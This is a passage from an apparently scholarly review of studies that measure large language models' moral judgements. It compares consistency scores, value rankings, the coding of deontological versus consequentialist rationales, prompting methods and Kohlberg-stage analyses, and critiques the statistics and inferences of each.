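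Models with very different patterns of answers can have the same average of 0.5. Suppose one model refuses the mother's request half the time in all six forms, while another refuses 90 per cent of the time in three forms and 10 per cent in the other three. Both have a marginal likelihood of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. To distinguish them, Scherrer and colleagues also computed the entropy within each form and averaged it, which gives 1 for the first model and 0.47 for the second. Their consistency score, 1 minus the average divergence of the six separate distributions from their mean, is 1 for the first model and 0.47 for the second, which is below their threshold of 0.6. The second model strongly favours one answer in each form, but the favoured answer changes between forms, and they warn against treating this as evidence of a belief.

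Most models chose the sensible action in the easy scenarios and were undecided in the hard ones, but seven showed clear preferences in the hard ones, with splits of about 80–20 on average. Four of these seven (GPT-4, two Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely with one another, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second cluster of mostly open models. All four preferred to refuse the mother. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced the shared pattern. They could not test this explanation, but someone who believes models have moral leanings would expect it.

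The word "beliefs" in the paper's title suggests more than the method requires. The paper counts a model as having an encoded belief if its probability of choosing an action stays consistent when the question changes form. It puts "choosing" in quotation marks and notes that researchers disagree about whether language models have agency. For that reason, it avoids questionnaires that ask respondents to describe themselves and uses situations in which a user might plausibly want advice. If a model gave no valid answer to a form of the question, the paper recorded the probability as 0.5, so a model that refuses to discuss assisted suicide looks undecided about it.

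Newer models give much less hesitant answers. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 302 of the hard scenarios to 22 models in the same six forms. For 19 of the models, the median probability of breaking the moral rule was below 0.5, and at most developers later releases were stricter than earlier ones. The scenarios have been public since 2023, so some models may have been trained on them.

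Sauter and Schirmer also changed morally relevant details by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member. Each change typically made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. A model can still have a moral leaning if its answers shift this way, just as a law-abiding person might smuggle medicine for their own child but not for a stranger. The strict models also shifted about as much as the lenient ones, so the differences between models largely remained.

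### Patterns across different tests

If models have moral leanings, these should also appear in tests other than MoralChoice. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024) gave 15 models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. One part covers impartial beneficence, roughly the duty to help strangers even when it requires personal sacrifice, and the other covers instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

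The researchers averaged over six wordings and ten repetitions, and judged 25 of the 30 measurements consistent enough to report, although they set the cut-off by eye. They then had experts vet 90 new statements. These gave similar averages for the nine models tested. GPT-4 scored 2.04 on instrumental harm and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.53, compared with 3.31 for a sample of the public. Many models, especially the smaller ones, endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than the public did.

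A strict utilitarian would accept both parts. The models usually supported generosity towards strangers but strongly opposed sacrificing anyone, a combination that didn't match the average of any school of philosophers in the comparison. A single scale from deontological to consequentialist would put such a model somewhere in the middle and hide this combination.

Other tests also support this view. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, assigned models random personas and found that answers on harm avoidance and fairness stayed skewed in one direction regardless of persona. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that model families differed systematically in their priorities across over 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve models to choose between values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences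 in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differ from one another and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grow with capability. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) provides weaker evidence. It reports that, of nearly 40 models, at least one from each major provider chose as if it had roughly stable preferences, but this doesn't show how many of the others did.

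In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five recent models to give a verdict on each of 100 scenarios and to choose the ethical framework behind it from six options. Gemini 3 Flash called its answers utilitarian about 59 per cent of the time, with thinking mode on or off, while GPT-5.5 called 41 to 45 per cent of its answers deontological. Yet without thinking mode, all five models reached the same majority verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios, so a tally of verdicts would miss much of the difference between them. The study is small, with three responses per scenario, and a label that a model picks for its own answer is weaker evidence than a reason it gives.

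### Averages and outlooks

The most direct challenge to this view concerns averaging. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, with each wrong violating a different moral value. If a model weighs values against one another, its choices should fit a ranking. For example, a model that judges harm worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should also judge harm worse than disrespect.

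Each of the five models was given twelve sets of choices, which varied in how severe the wrongs were and which came first. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking on the loosest test, which only requires the model to favour the higher-ranked wrong in each pair at least half the time. Only eight fitted when the model had to do so nine times in ten. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking. These four rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. None of the averaged rankings matched any of the separate sets it came from.

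A small invented example shows how this can happen. The table gives the probability that a model judges the first wrong to be worse.

| Pair | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Disloyalty or disrespect | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Harm or disrespect | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In Set 1 the choices are circular, with harm worse than disloyalty, disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than harm. In Set 2 disloyalty comes first. The averages rank harm first, then disloyalty, then disrespect, an order that appears in neither set.

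This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a model's "hierarchy of values" from pooled data, but less so for a modest claim about leanings. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that did fit a ranking, so we can still say that a model usually treats physical harm as very bad, even where a full ranking isn't justified. The models also differ in how often their choices fit a ranking, and GPT-5.2's did in ten sets out of twelve. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities off the first word fragment of each answer, with reasoning switched off, so their result is about answers given without reasoning first.

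### The reasons in 640 trolley problems

Researchers have to code free text to find out whether the reasons models write also show leanings. The most extensive attempt is MoralLens, the framework behind the self-driving-car study by Samway and colleagues. They drew their sixteen rationales from about 100 answers they had read themselves. Humans checked their judge, which had an F1 of 0.82, on answers from only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

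| Filed as consequentialist | Filed as deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Treat everyone as equals |
| Save those with the most years left | Choose at random |
| Save those who will contribute most | Follow the law |
| Save those who have contributed most | Protect the vulnerable |
| Save those with the most dependants | Protect the underprivileged |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Put the innocent before wrongdoers |
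| Save the weak, so that everyone may survive | Give weight to the welfare of animals |
| Save those whose survival would inspire others | Put humans before animals |

The main result is the gap, which is the consequentialist share of the rationales minus the deontological share. If every rationale belongs to one of the two families, a gap of g means that a fraction (1 + g)/2 of them are consequentialist. A second score, used only for cases with unequal groups, is the share of the possible extra lives that the model saved by choosing the larger group. Choosing at random would score 0.5 on average. The table gives averages over all models.

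| | Reasons before decision | Decision before reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, all cases | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Gap, age cases | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gap, gender cases | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Gap, social status cases | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Gap, fitness cases | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Share of extra lives saved | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues write in their summary that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, but their average doesn't quite support this. A gap of 0.052 means that about 53 per cent of the rationales were consequentialist, which is close to an even balance, and deontological rationales were ahead only in the gender and status cases. There is better evidence that the balance changes with the order of rationale and decision, since the consequentialist share rose to about 62 per cent when the model gave its decision first.

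In every model, reasons were more deontological when the two groups were equal in size and more consequentialist when they were not, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Some of this follows from the design, because "save the most lives" gives no reason to choose between one girl and one elderly woman. Capability correlated significantly with the gap in each kind of case, but not with the overall gap. A model with an overall gap near zero may still be strongly consequentialist in one kind of case and strongly deontological in the other, so averaging again hides the difference. A separate figure for each kind of case describes such a model much better than one overall number.

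Training also affected the answers. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts. The gap was higher in five of the six reasoning models, with an average increase of 0.16 across all six pairs, and all six saved more lives than their counterparts. The two cleanest comparisons used Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on or off, and the gap was 0.17 and 0.22 higher with it on. With only six pairs and p-values just above 0.04, the pattern could easily weaken in a larger sample.

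They also compared four models before and after training on preferred answers. The gap fell by 0.05 to 0.15 in the three larger models and rose by 0.07 in the smallest, while the answers from all four saved more lives after the training. These shifts fit the idea that leanings come from training, although the gap didn't move in the same direction in every model.

Models that reasoned first gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved more lives. One possible explanation is that the gap covers all the cases, while the lives score covers only those with groups of unequal size. Another is that a model can write that every life has equal worth, which is coded as deontological, and then save the larger group for that reason. Consistent with this, models that appealed to equality more often also saved more lives. Across models, the gap and the lives score were not strongly correlated. The gap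 may well describe which reasons a model tends to state, but it is a poor guide to what the model will choose. Counting the stated reasons also can't show whether they helped produce the choice.

### Which family a reason belongs to

Samway and colleagues classify "save the vulnerable" as deontological, presumably because people often speak of a duty to protect the weak. But a consequentialist can also favour a frail person because the same injury would do them more harm, and some consequentialists give extra weight to the interests of whoever is worse off. An answer that says only that the child is more vulnerable could rest on any of these reasons, but the scheme classifies it as deontological.

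One published example involves a choice between two homeless people and two executives. The model called a coin flip morally preferable, then chose to spare the homeless people because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. The judge assigned four labels, all deontological, so the answer scores −1, even though the model based its final choice on what would happen to people after the crash.

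In other doubtful cases, an answer is coded as consequentialist but doesn't depend on consequences. "Save those who have contributed most" rewards people for what they did in the past. That is an appeal to desert, much like "put the innocent before wrongdoers", which is coded as deontological.

These choices can change the result substantially. If ten equally weighted rationales are split evenly between the two families, the gap is 0. If two of the deontological ones are "save the vulnerable" and a researcher reclassifies them as consequentialist, the split becomes seven consequentialist to three deontological and the gap becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, even though the model's answers are the same.

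Moving a share m of the rationales from one family to the other changes the gap by 2m. Reclassifying 9 per cent of them would therefore shift it by 0.18, as much as the whole difference between reasoning first and deciding first. Comparisons are safer than absolute levels. If "save the vulnerable" is equally common in both conditions, reclassifying it raises both gaps by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The claim that a model leans deontological thus depends heavily on how the rationales are classified. A claim that it leans further that way than another model depends on the classification only if the two models use the disputed reasons at different rates.

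Samway and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes clear boundaries, when some rationales could belong to either theory, or to a third, depending on context. They add that much of what they call consequentialism is only act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. A rule utilitarian follows rules because good comes from people following them, and could easily sound like a deontologist. They also point out that both families of theories come from Western philosophy and leave out traditions such as virtue ethics and care ethics.

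This is candid, but it leaves open how much the results would change. They compared five ways of weighting the codes. Repeating that comparison with three or four disputed codes moved to the other category would show which findings hold up, without requiring new answers from a model.

A finer coding scheme could help with part of this. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), the judge marks each possible reason as absent, mentioned but not acted on, or acted on, and then names the one that most influenced the decision. In the case of the homeless people and the executives, the judge would have to say whether that was the coin flip or the prospect of recovery. Its answer would still be an interpretation of the text, and the chosen reason would still have to be assigned to a family.

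### Same verdict, different grounds

Even with these faults, coding reasons can reveal differences that verdicts do not show. Machidon provides the clearest demonstration so far. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the items, about as often as any two annotators agreed with each other. On verdicts alone, the models look similar to the human annotators.

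In one item, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The annotators and the models all rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant, since a driver owes the toll whether or not the car is stolen, but every model classified it as morally wrong. The models' answers reflected the most shocking fact in the story, while most of the annotators considered whether the excuse answered the question.

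The same pattern appeared in the items about duties and excuses. Annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, 38 per cent of the time, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. When annotators named a moral principle in these cases, the most common was keeping promises, at 27 per cent. The models cited it far less often and cited harm, respect and justice more. A model that fails to account for promises might still give the expected verdict on a stolen car but go wrong when only a promise is at stake.

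The difference in reasons is harder to judge, because people's reasons vary too. Machidon measured overlap as the number of principles that two respondents both chose, divided by the number that either chose. If one picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and promises, the overlap is 1/3. On everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between annotators and 0.35 between annotators and models. On duties and excuses, it was 0.27 between annotators and 0.24 between annotators and models. Those differences are modest, and each item had only three annotators, from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. The three leading models overlapped far more with one another, averaging 0.69 on everyday cases and 0.48 on duties and excuses. These models come from three different companies, as did those in the cluster that Scherrer and colleagues found in 2023.

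However, Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from the annotators' than Claude's was, even though Claude and Gemini scored almost the same on verdicts, at 0.889 and 0.887.

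## The view that good examples bring out moral ability a model already has

Studies of moral leanings mostly average a model's answers over several ordinary wordings of a question. That average can understate a model's ability, because the model may fail a bare question that it could answer well with a better prompt. In the earlier notation, with k now standing for "gives the right verdict", these studies average P(k | d, w, e) over the wordings w. Researchers measuring ability instead look for the wording w and demonstrations e that maximize this probability.

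The argument is that a model can learn little from a few demonstrations. They don't change its weights, the numbers set in training. If a question has four possible answers, each correct answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so the answers to five demonstrations carry at most ten bits, which is too few to teach moral reasoning. So if five demonstrations raise a model's score by 20 points on a large set of new cases, most of the knowledge behind the improvement must come from training, and the zero-shot score understated what the model could do.

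Success is also stronger evidence that a model has moral ability than failure is that it lacks it. A model that has the ability can still fail because it misread the format, settled on a verdict too early or ignored the one unusual detail in the story. It is much harder to get many varied cases right without some ability to judge them. This holds only if the prompt doesn't give the answers away, since almost any model can repeat what it has just read.

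### Early prompts for moral questions

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Delphi on a collection of 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers about everyday situations. Delphi judged killing a bear to save a child "okay" and killing one to please a child "wrong". On unseen examples from the same collection, it was right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, which the researchers prompted but did not train on the collection. They concluded that models like GPT-3 lacked moral sense and needed explicit teaching. But knowing how the collection's annotators tend to judge also helps a model score well on this test, and Delphi had a huge number of examples to learn that from.

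Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, used cases that were less likely to resemble anything in a model's training data. Their 148 short stories concern three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and a rule they invented for the study, no "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. In one story, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar. In another, a child jumps into the pool to escape a bee. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched what most of the people they surveyed said.

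Their method, MoralCoT, uses no demonstrations. They asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, what the rule was for, whether breaking it in this case would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer went into the prompt before the next question. The last question was whether, given all this, it was OK to break the rule.

| | Weighted F1 | Accuracy (%) | Errors that wrongly kept the rule (%) |
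|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 46.0 | 60.8 | 100 |
| Delphi | 48.5 | 61.3 | 98 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 53.9 | 64.4 | 99 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1 | 67 |

Delphi barely beat a rule of always saying "no", so its high score on the training collection did not carry over. MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's F1 by more than ten points, but its accuracy by only 1.7 points, or two to three stories. The gains differ because InstructGPT almost never allowed an exception when asked directly, as the last column shows. These averages imply that MoralCoT's questions led it to allow roughly 18 more exceptions that people also allowed and 16 more that people rejected. That is somewhat better than picking at random, since people allowed an exception in only 39 per cent of the stories. Still, the questions increased how often the model said "yes" more than they improved its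 choice of when to say it.

InstructGPT also answered the intermediate questions badly. When asked whether an act was consistent with the rule's purpose, it had an F1 of 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. So sound reasoning about purposes can't explain much of the gain. The questions may have helped mainly by drawing attention to details other than the rule.

A year later, Ma, Mishra and colleagues added demonstrations to the prompt in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023). They used Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test in which each question describes two actions, such as driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. The model has to choose whether both actions are wrong, only the first, only the second, or neither. The test's designers meant to include only clear cases.

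The zero-shot method had five steps. The model, Google's Flan-PaLM, wrote "what if" questions about the two actions, answered them, summarised what it had found, chose the best of several summaries, and gave a final answer. For the few-shot version, the researchers took five questions from the test's development set and wrote out the reasoning for each themselves. They compared this with a direct answer and with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using either a single answer or the majority of five.

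| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot, single | Zero-shot, majority | Five demonstrations, single | Five demonstrations, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Step by step | 53.2 | 50.0 | 75.3 | 78.6 |
| Thought experiment | 66.2 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 80.5 |

A question counts as correct only if the model is right about both actions. If its chance of being right about each is p, and the two judgements are independent, it gets p² of the questions right. A rise from 57.1 to 80.5 per cent of questions correct then corresponds to a rise in p from about 76 to 90 per cent.

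The step-by-step row is the best early evidence for the ability view. Telling the model to think step by step made it slightly worse without demonstrations, but with five worked examples it gained 22 points. Part of the reason may be that, without demonstrations, the model sometimes chose a letter that didn't match its judgement. In one printed example, the question was about writing answers on a test and cutting children's hair. In one zero-shot attempt, the model concluded that neither action was wrong, then chose the option in which the first is wrong. In another, it decided that the haircuts were not wrong, then chose an option in which they are. Both judgements were right, but both answers counted as failures. Demonstrations of how to turn a judgement into a letter would fix this without teaching the model anything about morality.

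The demonstrations also contained moral content. In the thought-experiment demonstrations, the written reasoning typically compared the outcomes of acting and not acting. A count of the model's consequentialist rationales would therefore partly measure the researchers' own style of reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers one model and one test.

### ProMoral-Bench

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, ran a much broader comparison on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They count eleven prompting strategies, although their results tables list ten. For the few-shot strategies, they gave every model the same five fixed demonstrations, with either the answer alone or the answer and a rationale of one to three sentences.

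Their two most relevant datasets are ETHICS, which contains short descriptions of behaviour to classify as acceptable or unacceptable, and Scruples, which contains longer accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit. For Scruples, the model has to say whether the poster, the other person, everybody or nobody is at fault, or answer "info", which Reddit users choose when they need to know more.

The researchers ran each prompt once, at temperature 0, and gave no error bars. They do report the number of items, n, which gives a rough standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of p. The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. An asterisk in the table marks a score that differs from the zero-shot score by more than two standard errors.

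| Accuracy | Zero-shot | Demonstrations | Demonstrations with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.911 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.926 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.877 | 0.919* | 0.924* |
| **Scruples** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.568* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.656* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.348 | 0.473* | 0.600* |
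| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.493 | 0.587* | 0.530 |

Demonstrations raised Claude's score on ETHICS by 0.002, with a standard error of 0.012, which is no evidence of a difference. Only DeepSeek clearly improved on that dataset. On Scruples, every model clearly improved with at least one kind of demonstration. All seven marked differences exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, even with sixteen differences tested at once. The calculation treats the two sets of items as independent, but they likely overlap, in which case an item-by-item comparison would probably be more precise.

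Gemini's result is the most striking. It scored 0.60 with demonstrations and rationales, compared with 0.49 for its next-best strategy, "first principles", in which the model lists the facts, relates them to a value and draws a conclusion. The difference is 0.107 (standard error 0.030). Gemini scored only 0.35 zero-shot, although it got 93 per cent of ETHICS right, also zero-shot.

The other three models could do about as well on Scruples without demonstrations. GPT-4.1 scored 0.596 when told to answer as an ethics professor, DeepSeek scored 0.590 with first principles, and Claude scored 0.630 with the same method, within the margin of error of its best result. The best score for every model was between 0.59 and 0.66. We would expect quite different prompts to lead to similar scores if they bring out an ability the models already have. But the Reddit labels could also limit the scores, because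 no model can match them perfectly if Reddit users themselves disagree. The professor prompt also relied on some labels, because Thomas and colleagues had each model write several acknowledgements of its role and kept the one that scored best on a development set.

With their version of the thought-experiment method, Gemini's score on Scruples fell to 0.154 on 100 items and Claude's fell to 0.333 on 50. The samples are small, but both drops are far too large to be chance. The researchers suspect that models lose track of the moral question over a long exchange. Whatever the cause, an elaborate prompt that helped one model in 2023 made newer ones look much less able. A low score after careful prompting can therefore understate ability, just as a zero-shot score can.

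Reporting the score of the best prompt tends to overestimate a model's accuracy. Suppose that ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 0.50 and a researcher tries each on 400 items. Each score has a standard error of 0.025, and the highest of the ten will be about 0.54 on average. To avoid this, researchers can choose the prompt using one set of items and report its score on another.

Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that demonstrations made little difference where models already scored above 90 per cent, but a large difference on a task with long stories and unfamiliar labels.

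### Structure without demonstrations

A model can't copy its labels from solved cases if the prompt contains none. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested twelve open models, from 3 to 123 billion parameters, without solved cases. In the baseline condition, the model gave only a verdict. The researchers compared this with three other conditions, in which the model gave reasons first, reasoned through a psychological list of values together with care ethics (an approach centred on empathy and relationships), or reasoned from first principles.

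In a regression on the accuracy scores that adjusted for model and dataset, giving reasons first added 3.6 percentage points, values with care ethics 3.7, and first principles 7.3. The table instead shows plain averages over the twelve models.

| Dataset | Items | Verdict only (%) | Reasons first (%) | First principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 18,387 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.8 |
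| UniMoral (English) | 582 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 69.3 |
| ETHICS, questions about duty | 3,536 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| The rule-breaking stories | 148 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

The last row uses the stories from Jin and colleagues. When asked only for a verdict, these models scored lower on average than the 60.8 per cent they would have got by always answering "no". With first principles, they scored clearly higher than that. A single model's score on 148 stories has a standard error of about four points, but the average rose on all four datasets.

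The gains were uneven across models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 64 to 75 per cent on the duty questions but stayed at about 79 on Value Kaleidoscope, where the larger OLMo model fell from 75 to 73. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the values-and-ethics pairing from 32 combinations, and first principles from six strategies, by testing two of the twelve models on these same datasets, which may have raised the reported gains a little. The 32 combinations averaged between 59.1 and 62.7 per cent, so the ethical theory named in the prompt seems to have mattered less than whether the model worked through the case in an orderly way.

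### Better judgement or better knowledge of the labels

All of these studies score agreement with human labels, and none grades the reasoning itself, for example with a rubric. A model can agree with the labels more often because it judges better or because it has learned how a particular group of annotators uses them. The second explanation is a serious objection to the ability view.

Many of the labels depend on convention. In the demonstrations that Ma and colleagues used, throwing a rock at a waterfall is labeled as not wrong, and inviting the class to the home of a girl who is embarrassed about living in a trailer park is labeled as wrong. In the demonstrations for ETHICS, offering a "chubby" friend a sweater with slimming stripes for picture day is labeled as acceptable. A thoughtful person could disagree with any of these labels and be marked wrong. The same applies to Value Kaleidoscope,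 where GPT-4 wrote the labels and people checked them.

The argument about ten bits also counts against the ability view here. Ten bits are far too few to teach a model morality, but they may be enough for it to learn that "nobody" is an acceptable answer when both sides have a point, or that annotators usually blame someone.

Scruples is especially open to this explanation. The zero-shot prompt lists the five labels without defining them, so the demonstrations are the first indication of what they mean. In all four models, the weighted F1 was also higher than the accuracy, which can happen only if a model uses some label less often than Reddit did, most likely a common one. The difference was between 0.055 and 0.066 zero-shot, and between 0.024 and 0.047 with demonstrations and rationales. The models seem to have been partly learning how often to use each label, although only a full table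 of their answers could confirm that.

Defenders of the ability view can reply that structured prompts help even without labels to copy, and the results from Chakraborty and colleagues support this. They can also cite a small test in which Thomas and colleagues gave Claude only the demonstrations labelled "author" or "other". Its Scruples score fell only from 0.656 to 0.629, still well above the zero-shot score of 0.546. The gain should have shrunk more if it had come from learning all five labels. But these two labels are the most prominent, so they may have been enough to teach most of the convention.

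Another reply, that the gains extend to unfamiliar cases, has limited support. MoralCoT helped most with the familiar rule about lines, raising F1 from 42 to 62. For the invented rule about the pool, F1 rose from 50 to 54 on just 28 stories, and the direct-question score varied by about 12 points between paraphrases of the prompt.

Thomas and colleagues also built 200 pairs of cases from ETHICS by changing one small detail, such as a negation or the person who acts. The change reverses the correct verdict in half of the pairs. A model that relies on surface features should do badly on the edited versions. The researchers report that examples made models more robust to such edits. But average accuracy on the edited cases across the four models was 0.924 zero-shot, 0.925 with demonstrations, and 0.914 with demonstrations and rationales. Even DeepSeek, which had gained four points on ETHICS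 as a whole, scored 0.915 without demonstrations and 0.910 with them. The unedited cases left little room for improvement, with zero-shot scores of at least 0.96, but the pairs still provide almost no evidence that demonstrations improve moral judgement.

A harder test would take the demonstrations from one dataset and the questions from another, with different annotators and labels. ProMoral-Bench took both from the same dataset and acknowledges that this may have inflated the few-shot scores. Experiments that alter the demonstrations could also help distinguish between the two explanations.

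## The view that coded answers show learned moral language

If a model can learn how annotators use their labels from a few demonstrations, it could learn how people talk when they give moral reasons from training on vast amounts of text. A code such as "Stage 6" or "deontological" might then accurately describe the wording of an answer but reveal little about how the model reached its verdict.

The argument depends on what else could have produced the same wording. Let L be an answer phrased in terms of rights and principles, and let R be reasoning that actually relies on them. Observing L multiplies the odds of R by this ratio:

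P(L | R) / P(L | not R)

Suppose that people who reason from principles mention rights and dignity in 60 per cent of their answers, and other people in 10 per cent. Such an answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker reasons from principles by six. But a language model has learned from many moral arguments, and its developers usually train it further on answers that raters preferred. If raters like answers that mention rights and dignity, the model learns to write them, however it reaches its verdicts. If it would write them 90 per cent of the time whether or not it reasons from principles, such an answer leaves the odds unchanged and is no evidence of principled reasoning.

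A ratio of 1 is not evidence against such reasoning either. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore stay neutral about what models can do and object only to inferring their abilities from the codes.

### Reasons written to order

In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) tested whether models could supply moral reasons on request. Each prompt described a situation, named a political identity ("liberal" or "conservative") and stated whether the act was moral or immoral. The model then wrote a justification of up to about 50 words. Simmons built 12,000 prompts from 3,000 situations and gave them to four models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and one from Meta's OPT family.

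Simmons coded the justifications with three versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. A foundation's score was its share of all the moral words in the text, so three care words and one authority word would give 0.75 for care and 0.25 for authority. Simmons measured the effect of political identity by subtracting the conservative score from the liberal score for the same situation and stance.

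The models reproduced the pattern that psychologists had reported for Americans. Their texts scored higher on care and fairness under the liberal label, and higher on loyalty, authority and purity under the conservative one. Of the 60 average differences (four models, five foundations and three dictionaries), 49 were in the expected direction, and the other 11 were all smaller than one point. The 60 results are not independent, because all three dictionaries scored the same texts, but 49 to 11 is still far from an even split.

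Larger models tended to imitate the pattern more strongly. The correlation with size was 0.69 in the OPT family, 0.23 in GPT-3, and 0.84 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 together. Each figure comes from only a few models, and GPT-3.5 had also received extra training.

The design matters more here than the size of the effect because the prompt fixed the verdict, so the justification can't have led to it. The same model defended and condemned the same act, using the vocabulary of either political camp. A coder who saw only the conservative half of the data might have concluded that the model was strongly concerned with authority.

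This shows that a model can write moral reasons that played no part in a verdict. It leaves open whether a model does so when nobody assigns it an identity or a verdict, since lawyers and debaters can also argue either side. The imitation may also have limits, because Lee and colleagues found leanings that persisted under random personas. Simmons also acknowledges the limits of coding with dictionaries.

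### Thirteen models near the top of Kohlberg's scale

Kasat and colleagues make the fullest case for the view, using models that had not been told what to conclude. They tested 13 models, from Ministral 8B, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to two DeepSeek models with 671 billion. Their six dilemmas were Heinz's story and five others, about a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Using three prompts for each dilemma and collecting three answers to each prompt would give 702 answers across all the models, and they report more than 600. Judge models assigned the stages.

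| Kohlberg stage | Models' answers (%) | Human reference (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 15 |
| 6 | 31 | 5 |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86 per cent of the models' answers but only 20 per cent of the human reference. The average stage was 5.20 with the plain question, 5.48 with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 5.61 with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. The differences between prompts were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but size explained only about 5 per cent of the variation, and no model averaged below 5.00.

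Kasat and colleagues also compared the stage of each answer's reasons with the action it recommended. The two were strongly associated overall (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for actions that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". It was strongest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and weakest in large models trained for reasoning.

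They call their explanation moral ventriloquism. They argue that training on preferred answers gives a model the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that leads people to it. People usually reach the higher stages late, if at all, and reason at different stages in different situations. But the models used the same elevated language in almost every situation, and even the smallest one used it.

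The researchers observe that post-conventional language is prevalent in the models' answers. They hypothesize that the models produce it without genuine moral reasoning, which they hold only evidence from inside the models could confirm.

### How much the stage counts support

The scale stops at 6, and the models' averages all lie between 5 and 6, so even large changes look small in stage points. If every answer is at Stage 5 or 6, an average of 5.20 means 20 per cent are at Stage 6, and an average of 5.61 means 61 per cent are. The philosopher prompt may therefore have tripled the share of Stage 6 answers. The difference of 0.41 is also larger than the standard deviation under either prompt (0.38 and 0.29). The non-significant test leaves the effect of prompting uncertain, so it doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out".

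They support their claim of "near-robotic" consistency with a reported intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model, although one of their charts shows a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1. As they describe it, the statistic treats the dilemmas as raters and the models as the things being rated. A high value therefore means that the models keep their positions relative to one another from dilemma to dilemma. It would stay high even if one dilemma raised every model by a full stage.

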